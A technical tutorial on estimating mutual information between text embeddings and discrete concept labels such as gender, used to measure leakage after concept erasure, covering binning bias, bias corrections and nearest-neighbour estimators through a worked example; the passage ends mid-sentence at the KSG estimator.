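# Estimating mutual information between continuous representations and discrete concept labels

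## What does mutual information between a representation and a concept label measure?

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Its unit is the bit or, with natural logarithms, the nat (1 nat is about 1.443 bits). In machine learning, it is one way to measure how much someone can learn about an attribute of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from the numbers a model computes for that text. This matters especially when a developer has tried to remove the attribute from those numbers and wants to report how much remains. Mutual information has a definite value, but the analyst has to estimate it from a finite sample, and the estimate can be far too high or too low.

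### Removing gender from text embeddings

A language model turns a text into a vector of real numbers, called the text's representation or embedding. Z denotes this vector, and each of its entries is a coordinate or activation. Much of the research on removing attributes uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. BERT, a language model from 2018, converts each biography into a vector of 768 numbers. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses about 256,000 of these vectors for training and 98,000 for testing. The concept label Y is a discrete attribute of each input, in this case gender, which takes two values in this dataset.

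A classifier that predicts profession from these vectors can use the gender information in them. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives the example of a résumé-screening system whose owner does not want a candidate's gender to affect who gets hired. Concept erasure tries to prevent such influence by transforming the representations to remove information about the concept while preserving as much other information as possible. The other information has to be preserved because, as Saillenfest points out, a function that sends every text to the same vector erases gender perfectly, along with everything else. The idea of concept erasure goes back to 2016 work on removing gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors.

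In the weaker sense, a concept disappears from a representation Z when no linear classifier can find it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives a transformation that achieves this while changing the representation as little as possible. The transformation makes the mean of Z the same in every class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the class means are equal if and only if no affine predictor (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant) achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, such as the logistic loss of ordinary classifiers. This property is called linear guardedness. For a two-valued label Y, it is also equivalent to zero covariance between Z and Y. Because LEACE estimates the means from data, the property holds on the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold on new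 data.

A stronger requirement is that no classifier can find the concept, and equal means do not guarantee this. A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept label from the representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) stresses that a nonlinear probe can readily recover the attribute after linear erasure. For every probe to fail, Z and Y must be statistically independent. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore define erasure as perfect when the mutual information I(Z;Y) is zero, and any mutual information that remains is leakage.

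A simple example shows the gap between the two demands. Suppose that, after erasure, Z is a single number and the two classes are equally common. Z is uniform on [−1, 1] when Y = 0 and on [−2, 2] when Y = 1. Both classes have mean 0, so the linear condition holds. LEACE would leave Z unchanged because it projects out the direction in which representation and label covary, and here there is none. But Z can still reveal the label, since a value such as 1.7 occurs only when Y = 1.

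### How many bits leak in the running example

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty about the label before anybody looks at Z:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The entropy of a two-class label is 1 bit when the classes are equally common. For an 80 to 20 split it is about 0.72 bits, because always guessing the majority class is already right 80% of the time. The entropy depends only on the probability p of one class and is called the binary entropy, usually written h(p).

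The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that is left after one has seen Z. At each value z the two labels have certain probabilities, those probabilities have an entropy, and H(Y|Z) is the average of that entropy over all z. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

In the running example the densities are flat, so the average involves only two regions. Class 0 has density 1/2 on [−1, 1], and class 1 has density 1/4 on [−2, 2]. In the inner region, between −1 and 1, the overall density of Z is ½·½ + ½·¼ = 3/8, so the region holds 2·3/8 = 3/4 of the inputs. In the outer region, where |z| lies between 1 and 2, only class 1 contributes. The density there is ½·¼ = 1/8, and the region holds the remaining 1/4 of the inputs.

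An input in the outer region leaves no uncertainty: it belongs to class 1. For an input in the inner region, the probability of class 1 is (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3, and the uncertainty is h(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits. So

H(Y|Z) = 0.75 · h(1/3) + 0.25 · 0 ≈ 0.689 bits

I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0.75 · h(1/3) ≈ 0.311 bits

or about 0.216 nats. Nearly a third of the one bit of gender information is still there after an erasure that every linear-guardedness check would pass.

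Guessing "class 1" whenever |Z| exceeds 1 and "class 0" otherwise is right 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a blind guess. The simpler rule "class 1 when Z exceeds 1" is right 62.5 percent of the time. This is consistent with the linear guarantee, which covers convex losses of a linear score, because counting mistakes after a cut-off is not a convex loss. He and colleagues similarly warn that a linear score can beat chance on AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other, even when the class means are equal.

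### The same quantity as a distance between classes

There is a second way to read the figure, and most estimators start from it. Bayes' rule says that p(y|z)/p(y) = p(z|y)/p(z). Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs (z, y). The left side becomes H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The right side becomes

Σ p(y) · D(P_y ‖ P)

where P_y is the distribution of Z within class y, P is the distribution of Z over all classes together, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ of the ratio between two densities, taken over draws from the first. This weighted sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class distributions, with the class frequencies as weights. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, uses the identity in both directions, so that an estimator of one quantity is an estimator of the other.

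In the running example, class 0 has density 1/2 everywhere it occurs, and the overall density there is 3/8, so its divergence is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415. Half of class 1's inputs lie in the inner region, where the ratio of class density to overall density is 2/3, and half lie in the outer region, where it is 2. Its divergence is therefore ½·log₂(2/3) + ½·log₂ 2 ≈ 0.208. Weighting each divergence by its class frequency of 1/2 and adding them gives 0.311 again. This version measures how little the two class distributions overlap, without reference to prediction. Because the weights are class frequencies, the same two distributions give a different value when one class is rarer.

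### Why the value lies between zero and H(Y)

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The weighted sum is therefore zero only when Z has the same distribution in every class as it does overall, which means that Z and the label are independent. Equal means and variances across classes are not enough. For Ross, one of the main attractions of mutual information is that it detects relationships in the means, variances or higher moments.

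The upper limit follows from I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Because Y is discrete, H(Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y). It equals H(Y) only if the class distributions do not overlap. Whether a representation has one coordinate or 768, it can carry at most 1 bit of information about a two-valued gender label.

Any invertible re-coding of Z leaves mutual information unchanged, so the cube of Z in the running example also carries 0.311 bits about the class. Taking the absolute value is not invertible, but |Z| still carries 0.311 bits because it loses only the sign, which is unrelated to the class. The class means of |Z| are 0.5 and 1, so a linear probe can use |Z| to predict the class even though it found nothing in Z. A nonlinear probe succeeds on Z directly because it can compute something like |Z| itself.

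The mutual information between Z and the label Y is finite even though Z is a deterministic function of the input. A deterministic relationship between two continuous variables can make their mutual information infinite, because one real number may then determine infinitely many digits of the other. But the label is discrete, so Z can provide at most H(Y) of information about it.

For text, determinism causes a subtler problem. There are only countably many texts, so an encoder's vectors form a countable set of points. If the text fixes the label and no two texts share a vector, each point belongs to one class and I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) exactly. It stays there after any erasure that keeps the points distinct, so the figure is correct but useless for judging such erasures. Saillenfest, who treats the label as a function of the text, avoids this problem by assuming that smoothing has spread the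 points into continuous densities; Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume finite support instead. When the text fixes the label and the vectors are distinct, a leakage of 0.05 bits only makes sense if nearby vectors are treated as interchangeable, and the analyst's method determines, often implicitly, how close they must be.

An eraser that works from Z alone cannot raise the leakage, because anything that can be computed from the erased vector could already be computed from the original. This is the data-processing inequality. This guarantee does not cover erasers that also use the true label. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that a variant of its method with access to the label can increase the information that nonlinear methods extract, even as it removes all linearly available information.

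For example, suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability in class 0, and is 1 with probability 0.75 in class 1. If the classes are equally likely, the leakage is about 0.05 bits. Subtracting each class's mean from its values gives −0.5 and 0.5 in class 0, and −0.75 and 0.25 in class 1. The class means are now equal, but the classes share no values, so the value determines the class and the leakage rises to its maximum of 1 bit.

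### What changes when one variable is discrete and the other continuous

For two discrete variables, textbooks often write mutual information in terms of three entropies, as H(Z) + H(Y) − H(Z,Y). This formula needs care when Z is continuous and Y is discrete, because the sum of their entropies has no fixed meaning. The entropy of a label is computed from probabilities and is never negative. The differential entropy of a continuous variable, −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz, is computed from a density, whose height depends on the unit of measurement. In the running example, the differential entropy of Z is about 1.811 bits. Dividing every value of Z by 8, which only changes the unit, lowers it to −1.189 bits, while the label's entropy stays at 1 bit.

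The difference between two differential entropies of Z does not depend on the unit of measurement, because changing the unit shifts both terms equally. The differential entropy of Z is log₂ 2 = 1 bit within class 0 and log₂ 4 = 2 bits within class 1, an average of 1.5 bits. Subtracting this average from the overall differential entropy of Z, 1.811 bits, again gives 0.311 bits. Ross derives his estimator from such a difference. A joint entropy of (Z, Y) also works if it is written as H(Y) plus the average differential entropy within the classes. The calculation fails if software treats the labels 0 and 1 as ordinary real numbers. The pairs (Z, Y) then lie on two line segments in a plane, which have no area, so the pair has no density and no finite differential entropy.

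*Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) shows the result of this mistake for an estimator that computes each of the three entropies from the distances between neighbouring data points. A label value's nearest neighbours are copies of itself at distance zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the estimated mutual information is also minus infinity. The true value for a two-valued label is between 0 and 1.

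Harder still is a coordinate that is itself part discrete and part continuous. A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, replaces every negative input by exactly 0 and passes positive ones through. Its output has an atom at 0 (a single value with positive probability) and is continuous above it. For such a discrete-continuous mixture neither kind of entropy applies, so the three-entropy recipe has nothing to start from. Mutual information still exists. Gao and colleagues use the general definition, which skips entropies altogether:

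I(Z;Y) = average over pairs (z, y) of log₂ [ dP(Z,Y) / dP(Z)dP(Y) ]

The expression in brackets is a density ratio. It measures how often representations near z occur with label y, relative to how often they would if the labels were shuffled at random. For a small neighbourhood around z, this is the probability that a representation falls inside it and has label y, divided by the product of the two separate probabilities. The density ratio is the limit of this quotient as the neighbourhood shrinks.

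Take z = 0.5 and y = 0 in the running example, with a neighbourhood that reaches a distance r to either side. The joint probability is ½·½·2r = 0.5r. The separate probabilities are 3/8·2r = 0.75r for Z and 0.5 for the label, and their product is 0.375r. The r cancels, and the ratio is 4/3. At an atom there is no r to cancel, because the probabilities stay positive however small the neighbourhood becomes, but the ratio still makes sense. That is what lets a single definition cover labels, densities and mixtures of the two. The whole calculation for the running example then fits in three rows:

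| Where Z falls | Label | Share of all pairs | Density ratio | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 0.415 |
| between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | −0.585 |
| beyond ±1 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is 0.311 bits. One entry is negative because an input of class 1 in the inner region has a position that makes class 0 more likely. Individual entries can be negative, but their average over the true distribution can't be. The ratio can't exceed 1/p(y), which is 2 here, and it reaches that limit in the outer region. With a discrete label, the ratio is therefore always finite, for any mixture of atoms and densities in the distribution of Z.

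### Missing a leak and inventing one

The discussion so far has used the true distributions. An analyst with a few thousand biographies has only pairs of vectors and labels, and must infer from them where the classes overlap. Two kinds of error can occur, one raising the mutual information estimate and the other lowering it.

One error is to miss a leak that exists. Suppose the analyst records only whether Z is positive or negative. In the running example, each class splits evenly between the two signs, so the estimate approaches zero bits as samples are added, because the sign alone omits the part of Z that differs between the classes. A check with a linear probe can fail similarly. He et al. note that if a linear probe is trained to the optimum on the data used to fit LEACE, it scores exactly at chance on that data by construction, so the result is no evidence about leakage on new data.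 A developer who trusts such a result may release embeddings that still reveal gender.

An estimator can also report a leak that does not exist. Suppose erasure has worked and Z is independent of Y. In a sample of 1,000 continuous values, each value occurs once, with one label. A method with fine enough resolution finds a single label at each location, treats the location as if it determined the label, and returns the full label entropy of about 1 bit. A developer who believes that number may reject an eraser that works, or erase more aggressively and lose information about profession unnecessarily.

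Ross found that the same method could overestimate or underestimate the mutual information on the same data sets, depending on how many data points he put in each interval of the continuous variable. With few points per interval, the estimate was too high, and with only one it equals the entropy of the label. With many points per interval, the estimate was too low, and it falls to zero when a single interval holds the whole sample.

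## What does sorting activations into bins do to the estimate?

Binning turns the estimation problem into counting. The analyst cuts the range of a coordinate into intervals, replaces each activation by the interval it falls in, and counts how often each label occurs there. Observed frequencies then take the place of the unknown probabilities, which gives the plug-in estimate:

Î = Σ (n_by / N) · log₂( n_by · N / (n_b · n_y) )

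Here N is the number of samples, n_b the number in bin b, n_y the number with label y, and n_by the number in bin b with label y. The sum runs over all pairs of bin and label that occur at least once. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio from the general definition of mutual information, computed over a whole bin instead of the shrinking neighbourhood.

Bins commonly have either equal widths or equal counts. Equal-count bins, which Ross uses, have their edges at the quantiles of the sample, so each holds the same number of points. Equal-width bins need a range, and a single extreme activation can stretch it so far that almost all the other samples end up in one bin. *On Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information of Continuous Distributions* (Moddemeijer, 1989) uses a range of three standard deviations on either side of the mean and neglects whatever falls outside.

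The same paper splits the bias of a histogram estimate into two parts. One comes from the histogram's limited resolution and range, and stays the same however much data there is. The other comes from the finite sample, and vanishes as the sample grows. For leakage, limited resolution lowers the estimate and the finite sample raises it.

### What merging values hides

A bin number is a function of Z, so by the data-processing inequality, binning cannot increase the true mutual information. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, uses binning to get a lower bound that rises towards the true information as growing samples allow finer bins. His analysis requires the analyst to fix the bins before seeing any data. The bound applies to the true distribution of the bin number, so an estimate from a sample can still be too high.

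In the running example, class 0 is spread over [−1, 1] and class 1 over [−2, 2], and the true leakage is 0.311 bits. To isolate the loss from binning, suppose the data are unlimited, so that observed frequencies equal true probabilities, and the analyst divides [−2, 2] into bins of equal width.

| Number of bins | Information in the bin number (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.311 |
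| 5 | 0.239 |
| 6 | 0.208 |
| 7 | 0.213 |
| 8 | 0.311 |
| 30 | 0.291 |

With two bins, the bin number gives only the sign of Z, which is unrelated to the class and so provides no information about it. With three bins, the middle bin runs from −2/3 to 2/3 and holds half of the inputs, and a third of those belong to class 1. The two outer bins hold the other half, and two thirds of those belong to class 1. In every bin, the remaining uncertainty about the class is h(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits, so the bin number provides 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits of information about the class.

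Using four bins loses no information about the label, because the bin edges include −1 and 1, where the class probabilities change. Each bin therefore merges only values with the same class probabilities. With five bins, the edges are at ±0.4 and ±1.2. The bin from 0.4 to 1.2 combines values that either class can produce with values that only class 1 can produce, and the estimate drops to 0.239 bits.

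Adding a fifth bin lowers the value because going from four bins to five moves the edges, and the useful ones at ±1 disappear. Splitting existing bins never lowers the value, because the finer bin number determines the coarser one and the data-processing inequality applies again. Going from two bins to four to eight splits existing bins, and so does going from three to six.

Equal-count bins have the same problem with different edges. Four of them have edges at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 and keep only 0.082 bits, while eight happen to have edges at ±1 and keep all the information. One advantage is that they don't depend on the coordinate's scale, so they group the same inputs together for Z and for its cube. Four equal-width bins on the cube keep only 0.112 bits, because the points ±1 no longer fall on bin edges after cubing.

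How fast the loss shrinks depends on the shape of the densities. In the running example, when the points ±1 fall in the middle of a bin (as with 2, 6, 10 or 30 bins), the loss is 0.623 bits divided by the number of bins. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for a family of divergences, showing that some partition into k bins has a discretization error of at most a constant divided by k. The loss shrinks faster for smooth densities. In Moddemeijer's approximation, it is proportional to the square of the bin width times an integral that is large when the density changes steeply. A density with jumps therefore needs more bins than one with gentle slopes.

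Far fewer bins could be enough if they were well placed. The running example needs only two, one for |Z| below 1 and one for |Z| above 1. For a label with two values, *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (2018) proves that the number of bins sufficient to keep a fixed share of the information grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the information to be kept, whatever the distribution of the other variable. The constant in the guarantee is loose, and for a share of 90 percent it already allows 520 bins. Good placement also depends on how the label probability varies with Z, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Choosing the edges from the labels in the same sample would break Paninski's condition, and edges that separate the labels by chance would make the estimate too high.

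### What finite counts add

Suppose erasure has worked, and Z is independent of a label with two equally common values. Both values are then equally likely in every bin, but the samples in a bin usually don't split evenly. Four samples, for example, do so only three times out of eight. In the other bins, one value looks more likely, and the plug-in formula counts the difference as information. These errors don't average out, because the plug-in estimate can never be negative.

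Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for decades, with stimuli as the labels and a neuron's responses as the bins. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain that chance differences between the response histograms make the stimuli look easier to tell apart than they are. They also explain that a plug-in entropy estimate is too low on average, because random irregularities make a distribution look less uniform than it is. The entropy of the response within each stimulus is estimated from fewer samples than the overall entropy, so it is underestimated by more, and subtracting it from the overall entropy gives an information estimate that is too high.

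The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Take a table with B occupied bins and C classes. In each cell let O be the observed count and E = n_b · n_y / N the count to expect if bin and label are unrelated, and write δ for the difference O − E. In nats, the plug-in estimate is

Î = (1/N) Σ O · ln(O/E)

When δ is small compared with E, each term O · ln(O/E) is approximately δ + δ²/(2E). The δ's sum to zero because the observed and expected counts have the same total. What remains is

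2N · Î ≈ Σ δ²/E

The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-square statistic, the standard test for independence in a table of counts. In large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with (B − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom. So with no leakage at all, the average estimate is about

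(B − 1)(C − 1) / (2N) nats

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, reaches the same expression by adding the biases of the three entropies, and checks it on 2,000 simulated samples from a two-by-two table. For this table, the formula predicts that 2N · Î averages 1. The simulated average was 1.05 with 50 observations per sample and 1.00 with 500.

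For 1,000 samples and two classes, the formula gives a bias of 0.0145 nats (0.021 bits) at 30 bins and 0.18 bits at 256 bins. With two classes, the bias is approximately 0.72 bits divided by the average number of samples per bin, so keeping it below 0.01 bits takes about 72 samples per bin. This fits a simulation by Ince and colleagues with 256 possible responses, where the bias became negligible from 8,192 trials per stimulus. That is 32 trials per response for each stimulus, or 64 samples per bin if there are two classes.

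A bias of 0.02 bits matters after erasure, because an analyst is then looking for small leaks. In Bâ's motor insurance example, which has three age classes of drivers and four classes of claim severity, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias either. The variance of a chi-square distribution is twice its degrees of freedom, so with 256 bins and 1,000 samples the estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.016 bits around a spurious average of 0.18. An analyst who drew several fresh samples would get reassuringly similar estimates. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically underestimate the error of the common estimators, partly because they describe the scatter and leave out the bias.

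The chi-square approximation fails when bins are sparse, because δ is then no longer small compared with E. With four samples in each of 250 bins, the formula gives 0.18 bits, but an exact calculation gives about 0.22. The four labels are all the same in 1/8 of the bins, split three to one in 1/2 of them, and split evenly in 3/8. These bins have entropies of 0, 0.811 and 1 bit, which average 0.781, so the estimate is 1 − 0.781, or about 0.22 bits. With a single sample in each of 1,000 bins, the formula gives 0.72 bits and the estimate is 1 bit. Moddemeijer also notes that the expansion behind the formula stops being useful when there are too many cells and some are almost empty.

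### Why sample size alone cannot set the number of bins

With a real leak, the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. The table below adds them up for the running example with 1,000 samples and equal-width bins. The last column shows the average estimate from the same bins when Z is independent of the label. All sampling terms are leading-order values, in bits.

| Bins | Unlimited data | Added by sampling | Average estimate | Average estimate with no leak |
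|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.311 | 0.001 | 0.312 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.239 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.291 | 0.011 | 0.301 | 0.021 |
| 42 | 0.296 | 0.015 | 0.312 | 0.030 |
| 256 | 0.311 | 0.092 | 0.403 | 0.184 |

The sampling term is smaller here than in the case without leakage because class 0 never falls in the outer bins, and sampling can't distort the class proportions in a bin that only one class can enter. With 30 bins, 16 overlap the range of class 0, so the leading term is 15/(2N) nats instead of 29/(2N).

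With 42 bins the errors nearly cancel, and the average estimate is within 0.001 bits of the truth. But the analyst can't rely on this, because the cancellation depends on the leak being 0.311 bits and having this particular shape. If a better eraser removed the leak completely, the estimate with 42 bins would still be 0.03 bits. Moddemeijer worked out the best grid for two normally distributed variables and found that the number of cells rises with their correlation. At zero correlation the best grid has one cell, which always gives an estimate of zero. The analyst would therefore have to know the strength of the dependence to choose the best grid for measuring it.

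Ross ran the clearest test of whether a simple rule for choosing bin size might work. He took a label with three values and a continuous variable whose distribution within each label was either a square wave or a Gaussian. For each distribution, he drew 100 data sets of 10,000 points, computed binned estimates for every possible bin size, and compared them with the exact mutual information. The best bins held about 100 points for the square waves and about 600 for the Gaussians, which works out to about 100 bins and 17 bins. Data sets of 400 points gave roughly similar results.

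The two kinds of data set had the same number of points and the same label frequencies and differed only in the shape of their densities, so no rule based on sample size and label frequencies could have picked the right bin size for both. The right size probably differed because square waves, unlike smooth Gaussians, have jumps, where the loss from merging shrinks slowly and finer bins help. Ross concluded that binning does worse than his nearest-neighbour estimator unless the analyst makes a lucky guess.

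There is also no general answer to whether bins should have equal width or equal count. de Matos Simoes and Emmert-Streib (2011), in *Influence of Statistical Estimators of Mutual Information and Data Heterogeneity*, tested both kinds of bins with each of four estimators on simulated gene-expression data. Equal-width bins with a standard bias correction did best, and with equal-count bins the four estimators performed about equally. However, they scored how well an algorithm recovered a known network of genes. That score depends on which pairs of genes get the highest values, so it is little evidence of whether the values are accurate in bits.

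### Subtracting the expected bias

The leading term of the sampling bias is known, so it can be subtracted. The Miller-Madow correction, from 1955, adds (m − 1)/(2N) nats to a plug-in entropy, where m is the number of bins with nonzero probability. In practice, m is usually the number of bins that contain at least one sample. The correction can be applied to each entropy in H(B) + H(Y) − H(B,Y), where B now stands for the bin number. This lowers the mutual information estimate by the amount the bias formula above gives, provided that every combination of bin and label occurs.

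The Panzeri-Treves correction allows for classes that cannot reach every bin. If B_y is the number of bins that class y can reach and B the number that any class can reach, the bias in nats is

[ Σ (B_y − 1) − (B − 1) ] / (2N)

with the sum running over classes. For the running example with 30 bins, this gives the correct 0.011 bits. An analyst who subtracted (B − 1)(C − 1)/(2N) regardless would remove 0.021 bits and so understate the leak a little. The difficulty is in knowing B_y. As Ince and colleagues point out, counting the bins in which a class has actually appeared gives too low a number, because some reachable bins stay empty by chance. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate it with a Bayesian procedure.

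A different approach avoids counting bins altogether. Quadratic extrapolation computes the plug-in estimate on the full sample, on its two halves and on its four quarters, and fits the results to

Î = I + a/N + b/N²

The fitted constant I is the corrected estimate. Computing it takes seven evaluations and relies on the bias following this curve from N/4 to N.

All of these methods assume that each possible combination of bin and label occurs many times. *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* shows what happens when some do not.

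This 2014 paper estimates the mutual information between two continuous variables using a histogram with 15 equal-count bins per variable and the Miller-Madow correction. The true value was 0.1784. The average estimate was 0.1854 from 1,000 points, but 0.3165 from 300 points. The histogram has 225 cells, so 300 points leave little more than one per cell on average.

A correction of this kind brings the estimate closer to the information the bin number carries about the label, but it can't recover information lost by merging activations into bins. With five bins in the running example, even a perfect correction would give 0.239 bits. Corrected estimates can also be negative. When the activations carry no information about the label, the estimates scatter around zero, and reporting every negative value as zero brings back part of the upward bias.

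### Soft bins

Hard edges cause a further problem in small samples, because a little noise can push a value across an edge and change the counts. *Estimating mutual information using B-spline functions* (Daub, Steuer and colleagues, 2004) lets each value belong to several neighbouring bins, with weights that add up to one. The weights come from B-splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. The order of the spline sets how many bins share a value. Order 1 is ordinary binning, and with order 3 each value counts towards three bins. The analyst adds up the weights instead of whole counts and puts the resulting frequencies into the usual formula.

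Their worked example has six pairs of numbers and three bins per variable. With hard bins, the bin of one variable determines the bin of the other, and the estimate is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With splines of order 2, the estimate is 0.45 bits. Six points are too few to tell which estimate is closer to the true value, but the difference shows how much the hard bin edges contributed.

On independent random numbers, the average estimate still fell in proportion to 1/N, but it was significantly smaller with order 3 than with hard bins. Daub and colleagues also compared an estimate from 300 related points with estimates from shuffled data, measuring the gap in standard deviations of the shuffled estimates. Moving from order 1 to order 2 roughly doubled the gap, and higher orders did not increase it further.

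For a concept label, only the activation needs soft bins, since the label is already discrete. The data-processing inequality still holds, because sharing a value between bins is equivalent to randomly assigning it to one of them with the given weights. But soft bins can lose information that hard bins keep. In the running example, the four hard bins keep all 0.311 bits because two of their edges are exactly at ±1, and softening those edges would lose some of that information.

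### Binning many coordinates at once

The sampling bias is rarely a concern for a single coordinate and a large data set. For the 98,000 test biographies in *MUtE*, with 30 bins and a two-valued label, the formula gives a bias of 0.0002 bits. But an embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and a histogram of several coordinates needs a cell for every combination of bins. Two coordinates with 30 bins each make 900 cells, and the bias is still only 0.007 bits. Three coordinates make 27,000 cells and a bias of at least 0.2 bits, and four make 810,000 cells, which is more than eight for every biography.

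Even with coarse bins, nearly every sample ends up alone in its cell once there are enough coordinates. Four bins on each of 10 coordinates make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. If 1,000 samples fall into these cells with equal probability, the expected number of pairs that share a cell is about one half. The cell then seems to determine the label, so the estimate is close to H(Y), or 1 bit for two equally common classes, even when erasure was perfect.

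Using all 98,000 biographies would not help much. About 91 percent of them would still be alone in their cells, and the estimate would average about 0.95 bits even with no leakage. Real coordinates are correlated, which crowds the samples into fewer cells and delays the problem somewhat. But splitting each of a BERT vector's 768 coordinates into just two bins creates more than 10²³¹ cells.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) documents this saturation in trained networks. The study groups inputs by which units of a ReLU network are active, which amounts to a joint histogram with a single bin edge at zero for each unit, then computes the plug-in estimate of the information between these groups and the label. One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each reduced to between 2 and 20 numbers. In networks with three layers of 50 units, up to 9,997 groups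 were occupied, almost one per image. With 10 or more input numbers, the estimates for these networks came close to the label entropy of 3.319 bits, and would have done so whatever the networks had learned.

The study reports occupancy, the number of occupied cells divided by the number of samples, to show how close an estimate is to this regime. It also tests four bias corrections. At occupancies above 0.9, the uncorrected estimates were on average 0.004 bits below the label entropy. Miller-Madow, in the form that subtracts (B − 1)(C − 1)/(2N), lowered the estimates by 5.4 bits on average, to an impossible value of about −2.5 bits. The other three corrections, two of them designed for categories with few observations, stayed within 0.07 bits of the label entropy. They correct each entropy separately, and when almost every sample has its own cell, the corrections for H(B) and H(B,Y) are nearly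 equal, so they nearly cancel.

A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but with a two-valued label the error is harder to spot. If each sample has its own bin and the classes are equally common, the same Miller-Madow formula subtracts about 0.72 bits from 1 bit. The remaining 0.28 bits look like a plausible leak even when there is none. Correcting each entropy separately, using its number of occupied cells, subtracts nothing, so the estimate stays at 1 bit. Quadratic extrapolation also fails, because the estimates from halves and quarters of the sample are saturated too, which makes the fitted curve flat.

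The Miller-Madow correction can reverse a comparison between networks. Across 15 networks trained on the digits, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* compares the estimates based on active units with those from ordinary binning of the last layer. With 30 bins per coordinate, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.82 without the correction and −0.89 with it, because the amount subtracted dominated the result.

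Estimates that agree across training runs can still be biased. Across five training runs of the same network from different random starting points, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.148 bits at occupancies below 0.05 and only 0.025 bits at occupancies above 0.3, where they were most biased.

The study's threshold for reliable plug-in estimates is an occupancy below 0.05, where the Miller-Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits. That is tolerable because estimates in that group averaged about 1.4 bits. Measuring leakage after erasure requires a stricter limit. With a two-valued label, an occupancy of 0.05 produces an estimate of about 0.036 bits even when the true mutual information is zero, and keeping this bias below 0.01 bits requires an occupancy below about 0.014. For a joint histogram with a million occupied cells, that would take more than 70 million biographies.

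## How do nearest-neighbour estimators handle a discrete label?

A nearest-neighbour estimator measures the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, for a fixed k, whereas a histogram counts the samples in a fixed region. A short distance means a high density, so the resolution adapts to the data and the analyst doesn't have to choose bin edges. In the running example with 1,000 samples, the third-nearest neighbour of a point between −1 and 1 is about 0.004 away. Beyond ±1, the density is a third as high and the distance is about 0.012.

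### From distance to density

Kozachenko and Leonenko turned this idea into an estimator of differential entropy in 1987. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, derive it in two steps. Take one sample z and draw a ball around it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. Let p be the probability that a new sample lands in that ball. The analyst doesn't know p, but its logarithm has a known average over all the ways the other N − 1 samples could have fallen:

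average of ln p = ψ(k) − ψ(N)

Here ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n it equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) − 0.577, which is a little less than ln n. The formula holds for any continuous distribution, because p behaves like the k-th smallest of N − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1.

The second step assumes that the density f is constant across the ball. Then p is f times the volume V of the ball, and

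ln f(z) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(N) − ln V

The entropy estimate, in nats, is the average of −ln f(z) over all samples. The only approximation in the derivation is treating the density as constant, which causes coarse-graining error, as a wide bin does.

With three neighbours, the density estimate at any one point is very rough. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) points out that a consistent density estimate needs k to grow with the sample. Entropy estimates still converge for any fixed k under weak conditions, because the rough density values average out over the points.

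### The KSG estimator for two continuous variables

Suppose the second variable, W, is also continuous, such as the person's age. The mutual information is H(Z) + H(W) − H(Z,W), and an analyst could estimate each entropy separately with the same k. But a neighbour in the joint space must be close in both representation and age, so the joint ball is larger than the balls for Z and W alone. The three coarse-graining errors therefore differ in size and don't cancel.

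Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's solution, known as the KSG estimator, is to use one radius for everything. The distance between two samples is the larger of their differences in Z and in W. For each sample, the analyst finds the distance to the k-th neighbour and counts how many samples are strictly closer than that in Z alone (n_z) and in W alone (n_w). The estimate is

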